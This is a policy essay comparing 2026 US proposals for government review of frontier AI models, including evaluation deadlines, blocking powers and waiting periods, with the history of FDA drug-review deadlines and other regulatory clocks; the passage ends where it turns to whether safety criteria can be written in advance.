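OpenAI published its blueprint for Congress on 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It calls for a statute requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and would then recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

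The statute would also set a time limit for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed that limit because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy without penalty.

The default outcome when a deadline is missed matters less here than in drug approval, because CAISI couldn't refuse a model even if it finished its evaluation on time. A developer could lawfully release a model after a damning evaluation or without one. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would lose an evaluation that might have embarrassed the developer into waiting or warned customers off.

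The words "other constraints" could let a developer benefit from its own delay. If the law allows 30 days and the developer takes 20 of them to give CAISI proper access to the model, CAISI could miss the deadline and the developer would be free to go ahead. Congress could let CAISI pause the clock when a submission is late or incomplete, but it would then need to prevent CAISI from doing so whenever the agency was busy.

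OpenAI is also vague about when the duty would begin. CAISI would first need enough technical expertise and operational capacity, and someone would have to decide when it had them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that most of what the regime needs to function doesn't exist yet, including threshold definitions and organisations able to do the assessments, and that policymakers would have to create much of it.

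### Anthropic's limited power to block

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which does include a government power to block. Two days later, Anthropic received the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive had none of the limits Anthropic had just proposed.

The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It deals with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A covered company would have to do the following:

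- publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and capabilities, when it releases a materially more capable model
- publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months
- report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days
- engage an independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator would see unredacted reports and the company's most capable models, and could publish its disagreements with the company's conclusions.

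Anthropic proposes several ways to block unsafe models and invites lawmakers to combine them. In the version it describes most fully, a government agency looks for specified violations. It could act if the company had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the company's own risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use.

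Most of these violations work roughly like rules, since a company can usually tell whether it has published a report. "Significant risk" is a standard, but one of the proposed safeguards would require the agency to rely on the developer's or evaluator's findings about the risk instead of its own assessment. This protects companies from an official who dislikes them, but it makes the outcome more predictable only if evaluators agree on what counts as significant. Companies might also look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

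Anthropic also proposes protections against arbitrary use of the agency's powers. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy instead of imposing it directly. In an emergency, the agency might act first, but the remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies through an expedited court process.

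The framework sets deadlines for companies but not for the agency's reviews. Amodei compares the plan with aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. The framework is looser than this, because a developer could release a model before the agency reviews it, whereas an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. The missing deadline does little harm if developers don't have to wait for approval. If Congress required a favourable test before launch, as the FAA does for aircraft, it would need to set a deadline for the tester.

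### Amodei's minimum wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines five principles for legislation and again rejects a general pause in AI development. Most of the principles extend the June plan to models that companies train and use internally. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. It could also stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the combination as close to a licence to train.

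The plan would add a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding or intervention. The waiting period is separate from the decision to sell the model, so customers might be able to use it for other work during that time.

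A review clock sets a deadline for the authority, whereas Amodei's period is the time a developer must wait even if nobody finds anything wrong. A fixed period would still help developers plan, but a qualified agency would have discretion to "increase it substantially", so developers would know only the minimum wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the wait would delay AI progress. Lifland is at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown. The group generously assumed that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In its model's median result, the wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The group considers both numbers highly uncertain. Anthropic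 has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

### Senator Warner's access periods

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S.5061 in July. The bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency each model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers that fail to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model remains available.

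Ninety days of that fine at the minimum rate would total $9 million, which is small for a leading developer. It would probably deter a company that cares about its relations with the government, but one rushing to beat a rival might treat it as a business expense.

The bill would also set up an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, within 90 days of enactment. U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition has the same advantage and drawback as the capability test in the executive order, and the words "could be modified" widen it further. This leaves room for argument about who must observe the fixed 21-day period.

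Warner has also backed a version that would give a safety board access 45 days before release. This is apparently the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent on 29 September. Any senator can block such a request by objecting, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* that Warner promised to keep trying.

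Developers can easily plan around a fixed period of government access if the government has no decision to make at the end. A developer that wants to launch on 1 June hands over the model by 17 April under a 45-day rule, or by 11 May under a 21-day rule. But the developer must then have a nearly final model ready by that date, or give officials a version that differs from the one the public will use.

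### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed bill on blocking began as part of a larger one. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered frontier models, workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The act remained a discussion draft, and in July they released a bill on frontier models alone.

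That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggests that the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Much of it resembles the state laws. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and would require a transparency report before or at deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

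One clause would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would contain only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer would also pay a fee. Officials would not judge the model before accepting the statement, although the requirement resembles a licence.

The bill leaves judging safety to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. The largest developers, those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, would each have to hire one. The organisation would assess whether the developer's safety measures ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is broad, and each organisation would propose its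 own benchmarks for applying it. A developer might therefore know its assessor's tests in advance but not whether another assessor would have used the same ones.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute in certain ways to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

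The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and may issue a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. The order expires after 45 days.
2. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which expires after 90 days.
3. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a fresh finding.
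4. Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.
5. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and from there to the appeals court.

If one order immediately followed the other, a developer could be delayed by 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Renewals have no stated maximum, so the dates don't cap the total delay. But they do make inaction favour release, because an official who wants to keep a model off the market has to sign a new finding every few months. Congress receives each order.

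The arrangement also requires the developer to start the challenge and the government to prove its case, which is a mixed answer to the question that split the justices in the Dallas case. However, the summary doesn't define "expedited" in days, and a 45-day order might expire before a court had considered it.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have been in a much better position in June, because the government would have had to state its reasons for the controls and the conditions for ending them. The controls lasted 18 days, well within the time allowed for a provisional order. It is less clear whether the Amazon report would have been enough for the government to meet the test of imminent catastrophic risk.

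Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so pointing to rival models would not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed a different argument, for example that the likely damage was far below the threshold.

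Section 8 would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an attempt to prevent a repeat of the June directive, but it might not succeed, since a future administration could claim to be controlling exports for another reason, such as keeping a technology from a particular country.

The bill would also require Commerce to write, within 180 days of enactment, minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the verification organisations, and criteria for when a modified model counts as new. Commerce could raise the computing power threshold, but the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. That clause does not let it lower the threshold. This protects developers from a sudden expansion of the law, but if training methods improve and a dangerous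 model needs only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover it. Anthropic saw the same problem and suggested adding, over time, a threshold based on capabilities.

The bill's requirements would take effect slowly by the standards of AI. If Congress enacted it on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June and large developers' safety frameworks at the start of 2028. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation within a year of the first one getting its licence, so they might not have an outside assessor until the middle of 2028 or later.

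### The Senate talks and the new Congress

In the Senate, Cruz has worked on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

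Democrats won both houses in those elections and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress. Bills that have not passed by then, including H.R. 9925 and S.5061, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any successor will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Whether federal law should override state AI laws will remain a question into 2027, whichever party writes the bills, and the answer affects whether the state laws' dates survive. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls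 this a bold bet because the federal replacement might not survive court review. If courts struck it down, developers could spend months unsure which reporting deadlines applied.

OpenAI wants a single national framework to replace the states' rules on frontier safety. Amodei argues instead that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A single set of dates is easier to plan around, but under Amodei's approach state laws would still apply if federal officials wrote weak rules or let their deadlines slip.

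### The dispute over blocking

OpenAI argues against an approval power partly because it wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and partly out of concern about competence. It says CAISI should take on new duties gradually, as it gets the staff and equipment for them. A weak evaluator that can only make recommendations wastes some of a developer's time, but if it can block releases, its mistakes keep useful products from everyone.

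Amodei argues for regulation in the June essay, but he first raises two more objections to it. The first, which he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. The second is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, so an early law may require useless paperwork and miss the real danger. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it supported only disclosure laws before 2026.

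Amodei thinks the balance has changed because the risks are now clear. He compares advanced AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people when badly designed or operated. His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where Mythos Preview had already shown what a model could do. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and thinks serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may come not long after. A regulator that tried to publish pass marks for all three risks today would have much better evidence for the cyberattack marks than for the other two.

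Lifland also supports a power to block, for less hopeful reasons. He expects "many huge problems" and thinks the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable under any legal process. He still prefers such a power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He would rather use rules where possible, and favours a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which officials can measure without deciding whether a model is safe. Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap slows companies regardless of how careful they are.

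The disagreement about blocking is therefore partly about measurement. If tests could reliably separate acceptable models from dangerous ones, OpenAI would have much less reason to worry about a gatekeeper, who would have little left to decide. Without such tests, whoever can block a model must use judgement, and the proposals differ mainly in who that is and how quickly a developer can challenge the decision.

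### The terms side by side

The table leaves out the stalled Senate negotiations and the June discussion draft. "Release" in the fourth column means the developer may go ahead when the period ends.

| Law or proposal | Criteria | Days | Default at expiry | Power to block | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Filing and reporting duties | No review period | Release needs no approval | None | No release decision to appeal |
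| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations; listed duties | No review period | Release needs no approval | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI evaluation; no pass mark | A statutory period, length not given | Release | None | No release decision to appeal |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Listed violations, including a finding of significant risk | No review clock | Not applicable | Yes, for four risks | Agency must sue, or expedited court review |
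| Amodei, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk; capability thresholds | 60 to 90 before use in AI research; agency may extend | Use in AI research allowed | Yes, including training | "Well-defined administrative process" |
| Warner's bills | Dangerous capabilities, actual or possible | 21 in S.5061; 45 in the other version | Release | S.5061 fines developers that withhold models | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 provisional, then 90, renewable | Order lapses; release | Yes, by emergency order | Expedited hearing, then federal courts |

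## What review deadlines do to decisions

In 1938, Congress gave American drug reviewers a deadline and let companies start selling a drug if the reviewers did nothing by then. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval, however late it comes. Congress brought deadlines back in 1992 and tied them to funding, but companies must still wait for approval. The Food and Drug Administration has therefore worked under both kinds of default, and researchers have measured what its staff did as deadlines approached.

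### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days of the company filing its application, the company could start selling the drug. The agency could postpone that date in writing, to no later than 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after a hearing. Officials therefore had to act only if they wanted to keep a drug off the market.

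On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans could already buy without a prescription. The historian Warsh (2018) recounts that enthusiastic reports from Europe made the application look routine, and the FDA gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors thought, "There will be no problems with sleeping pills."

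Kelsey found the evidence thin. On 10 November, with the 60 days almost over, she wrote to Merrell that its application was incomplete. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, the faults she listed included unfinished animal and human studies and a lack of data on long-term safety. Her letter neither approved nor refused the drug, but it started a new 60-day period. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that the period restarted several times because she kept asking for evidence.

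Merrell's staff badgered Kelsey by phone and memo and complained to her superiors, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were reporting birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The drug came off the German market in November 1961. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later, by which time the 60-day review had lasted about 18 months.

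The clock stop was the main reason thalidomide was still unapproved in the US when it was withdrawn in Germany. Without it, the longest postponement the Act allowed would have run out in March 1961, eight months before the German withdrawal. Kelsey would then have had to defend a refusal at a hearing with only the doubts she had at the time. People remember the case because she turned out to be right, but the same power would have let a reviewer with worse judgement hold back a harmless drug for 18 months, and Merrell had no way to know what would satisfy her.

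In 1962 Congress ended approval by default. Companies now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that these rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and an application of the usual size might have included too few newborns to show it. If they are right, thalidomide could have passed the tests that anyone in 1960 would have thought to require. A reviewer who was merely dissatisfied, but could stop the review clock, protected Americans better than a list of criteria would have.

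### Fees and target dates

The 1962 law required the FDA to act within 180 days. But if the agency missed this limit, the drug stayed off the market and the agency lost nothing, so the limit had little effect. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, distinguish real deadlines from nominal ones and treat the FDA as having had no time limit in the two decades before 1992. Critics in those years complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused.

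The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patients' groups. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would aim to decide on nine applications out of ten by a target date. Drugs that had no satisfactory alternative, or greatly improved on existing ones, got "priority" review, with a target of six months. The target for other drugs was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that the listed fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, and total fee revenue from $36 million in 1993 to $90.8 million in 1997. The agency spent most of the money hiring reviewers.

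Today the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the six or ten months start only after that. If the company sends major new data during the review, the FDA can add three months. The agency meets its target date by either approving the drug or sending a letter listing what is wrong with the application.

No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but missing them can cost the agency money. Carpenter and colleagues describe the risk of losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. They also note that because the target counts only decisions made on time, the FDA has much less reason to hurry once a date has passed.

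AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by a US health research agency, reports that review times averaged 31 months for new drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and under 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001. But the extra funding and the deadlines were introduced together, so these averages can't show how much each contributed. More reviewers would have shortened the queue even without a deadline. If Congress gave CAISI a deadline but no extra staff, it would be copying only the cheaper half of the arrangement.

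### Approvals just before the date

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of the new deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Three FDA officials, led by Clark Nardinelli, disputed the result in the same journal. Carpenter and three new colleagues studied the question again in 2012 with data from a longer period.

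They first asked whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs, using a sample of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approved a drug that month if it was still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the estimate for the sixth month was about eight times the estimate for the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Reviews before 1992 had no such peak.

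Standard drugs provide stronger evidence of the deadline's effect. Their approvals peaked in month twelve when the deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after it moved to ten months, although the drop after month ten was too small to be statistically significant. It is hard to think of anything else that would move the peak this way.

Carpenter and colleagues then studied the safety of 337 drugs that companies had submitted under the deadlines. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved earlier or later.

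| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 3.27 times as high |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | 1.54 times as high, not statistically significant |

Safety alerts were also significantly more common. If companies withdrew 2 in every 100 of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean they withdrew about 12 in every 100 of the drugs approved just before the deadline. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range for the odds ratio from about 1.5 to 32.

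A rushed reviewer might miss a danger or write a poor label. Reviewers might also finish easy drugs early and argue about troubling ones until the last day, so late approvals would look worse even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. They also compared drugs matched on such features, and the pattern generally held. However, none of those measures records how worried the reviewers were about a particular drug, and worry could both prolong a review and predict trouble later.

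There is some direct evidence of rushing. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they lacked time to debate applications and hurried to finish labels at the end of reviews. Doctors learn from the label which patients shouldn't take a drug and what to watch for. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often on drugs with deadlines. If this is how the harm happened, a deadline can make the public less safe without changing which products get approved, because it leaves less time to set the conditions of use.

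Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found no such effect in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which studied 219 drugs from the FDA's internal database. By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither outcome was associated with when in the review period the drug was approved. With only 11 withdrawals, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

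Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act and found no significant difference in how often they received black box warnings. This comparison can't detect a problem limited to the last two months of a review, but it is some evidence against rushing as the explanation. If deadlines had caused many bad approvals, the overall rate should have risen, unless the new reviewers hired with the fees made up for it. If reviewers merely left the hard drugs until last, the overall rate would have stayed the same, as it apparently did.

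The debate has been between two small groups. Nardinelli co-wrote the reply and both studies that found no effect, and Carpenter co-wrote both papers that found one. The evidence for an effect on timing is about as strong as it can be without an experiment. The effect on safety is plausible but unsettled.

All these studies also leave out drugs the FDA never approved. A letter listing faults also meets the deadline, so a reviewer short of time could send one and get another round of review. Nobody can tell from a sample of approved drugs how often this happened, or how many good drugs it delayed.

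### Surges at the end of the year

Officials also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 into the 2010s. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

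Formal targets can't easily explain this, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA reports its output for a year ending in September, so a wish to improve that report would produce a surge in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The estimate is firm for Europe but statistically marginal for the United States. The difference was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if workload caused it. The December drugs were no more novel than the others. Companies also didn't seem to be timing their applications to reach distracted reviewers, since American drugs with a December target date, regardless of when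 they were approved, were no more harmful than others.

Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the cost in lives. Officials in the United States and the EU approved about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time of year had about 1,200 reports of harm on average:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 ≈ 18,500 extra reports

About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. But a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. Widely used drugs also attract more reports, although the American results held when the researchers adjusted for use. The researchers can't say whether the surges are bad overall, because if regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty approval may be closer to the right decision.

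An AI regime without a fixed review deadline would therefore still face other deadlines. Its officials would have holidays, elections and summits to work around, and developers would remind them of planned launch dates. Outsiders would not know which of these dates had influenced a decision. If the review deadline is fixed and published, researchers can at least check whether decisions cluster just before it, as Carpenter did.

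### Earlier access weighed against harm

Faster reviews may let more harm through, but they also get useful drugs to patients sooner. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied the speed of review rather than the last weeks before a deadline. She counted the serious reactions reported in the first two years of each of 310 drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. According to AHRQ's summary, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more that ended in death.

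The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths, or about 57 each, so an 11% increase is about six more deaths per drug. In exchange, patients got the average drug ten months earlier. Whether that is a good trade depends on the drug. Six more deaths might be easy to justify for the first treatment for a fatal disease and very hard to justify for another sleeping pill.

Olson adjusted for how many people used each drug, how ill they were and how novel the drug was. But the FDA deliberately speeds up its review of drugs for desperate patients, and no adjustment for that is likely to be perfect. She also found that the fees had little association with harm once she accounted for review speed, which is some evidence against the suspicion that reviewers were lenient with the companies that paid them.

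The most favourable assessment of the 1992 Act is *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008). They estimated that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called the second figure an "extreme upper bound" because they had attributed every withdrawal to the Act and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

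The estimated benefits and harms are less comparable than they look. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic gains from earlier sales and converted the money into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. They based their estimate of harm on side effects that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to report to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases.

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used the records of a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died, each losing about 16 years of life, Vioxx caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years, over ten times the supposed upper bound for all the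 withdrawn drugs together.

A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths from Vioxx as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that a slower review would have kept the drug off the market. Yet the verdict on the whole Act can depend on this one drug. A verdict on AI deadlines would depend even more on single cases. If most models are harmless and one in fifty could help somebody cause a disaster, a regulator with the wrong deadline could still have a good record for years.

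### Clocks for drug trials and phone masts

The United States still lets some applications succeed by default. A company that wants to test an experimental drug on people must send the FDA its plan and its evidence so far. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives them, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". It can do so if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the company has sent too little information to judge it. It can also impose a hold while the trial is running.

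This default is less alarming than the old rule on sales because an early trial involves few volunteers, doctors watch them closely, and the FDA can stop the trial. Thalidomide showed the danger of having no check at this stage. While Kelsey was holding back the application, Merrell gave tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called research, and the law did not require the company to ask the FDA first.

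Giving a frontier model to a few selected partners resembles a trial more than a sale, because the developer knows who the users are and can cut off their access. Default approval would be easier to defend for that step than for a public release. The comparison is weaker if the partners receive the model's weights, since the developer may not get every copy back.

When an American city misses the deadline for deciding on a phone mast, the consequence depends on the type of request. Federal law requires cities to decide on wireless equipment within a "reasonable" time, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined in 2009 as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. If a city misses these deadlines, the company can sue, and the city has to justify the delay to a judge. In 2012 Congress ordered cities to approve small changes to existing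 masts, and the FCC then set a 60-day limit for these requests. If a city misses that limit, the change is approved automatically once the company notifies the city in writing.

The FCC applied automatic approval to changes that a city has to approve anyway. Whether a change qualifies depends mostly on measurements, such as how much taller the mast would become, so a city that misses the deadline loses little when the decision is made without it. In 2018, the FCC shortened the review periods for small 5G equipment to 60 and 90 days but decided against automatic approval.

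Its rules on clock stops are stricter than anything Kelsey faced. For a change to a mast, the city has 30 days to say that an application is incomplete. It must list every missing document and identify the published requirement for each. If the company's next submission is still incomplete, the city has 10 days to say so, and it can ask only for documents on its first list.

| Review | What stops or restarts the clock | If time runs out |
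|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938 to 1962: 60 days | Finding the application incomplete; written postponement to day 180 | Sales may begin |
| New drugs since 1992: 6 or 10 months | Major new data can add 3 months | Sales stay barred; the FDA risks its fee income |
| Drug trials: 30 days | A clinical hold | The trial may begin |
| Small changes to masts: 60 days | One list of missing documents, within 30 days | The request counts as granted |
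| New towers: 150 days | A similar notice of missing documents | The company may sue |

A city can list what it needs at the start because phone masts are familiar. Under the same rule, Kelsey could not have asked about anything she learned after her first letter. Reviewers of frontier models are closer to her position. Their best reason to ask for more time may be a surprising test result in the third week, which no published checklist would include. But a deadline means little if officials can stop the clock at will, so the law could require written reasons for each stop, which a court or Congress could at least read.

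### The cost of 30 days

A delay that costs a drug company very little can cost an AI developer a lot. In a hypothetical example, an AI model stays at the frontier for four months before a rival overtakes it, while a drug has twelve years on the market before cheap copies arrive. Each earns $1.2 billion in profit, spread evenly over its period.

| | Frontier model | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Time before competitors catch up | 4 months (120 days) | 12 years (4,380 days) |
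| Share lost to a 30-day delay | 25% | 0.7% |
| Profit lost | $300 million | About $8 million |
| Profit lost per day | $10 million | About $270,000 |

The example exaggerates the difference in some ways. A model still earns money after a rival surpasses it, and if the rival also has to wait 30 days, the delay may not change which developer is ahead. A developer that knows about the 30 days well in advance can also plan around them. Still, a company that loses $10 million a day has a strong reason to want a fixed limit. It will accept quite a strict review if it knows when the review will end, but will otherwise spend a lot on lobbying.

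The same arithmetic makes rushing more likely. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues illustrate how deadlines work with a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a paper. The rule matters a great deal for a professor who takes an hour but changes nothing for one who takes 15 minutes. The FDA can read a drug application thoroughly in ten months, after the company has spent years on the trials. For a frontier model, government testers may have to produce much of the evidence themselves during the review. If they took ten months, the model in the example would be out of date before they finished. Officials had GPT-5.6 for about six weeks before its public release in 2026, so a 30-day limit on the whole review would have cut it short.

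An official near the deadline will feel pressure to approve a model even if, unlike under OpenAI's proposal, it can't be released when the deadline passes without a decision. Each extra day costs the developer another $10 million, and its executives will call the official's superiors, as Merrell's did. Approval relieves that pressure immediately. If it was a mistake, that may not be discovered for months or years, and by then other people may have to answer for it.

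## Whether safety criteria can be written in advance

Officials could answer a developer's impatient executives more easily if the law already defined when a model is safe enough to release. Drink-driving laws show what such a definition requires. They specify a quantity, the alcohol in a driver's blood, and a threshold, 0.08% in most American states. Courts broadly accept the tests that measure it, and researchers have linked blood alcohol levels to crash risk by comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't.

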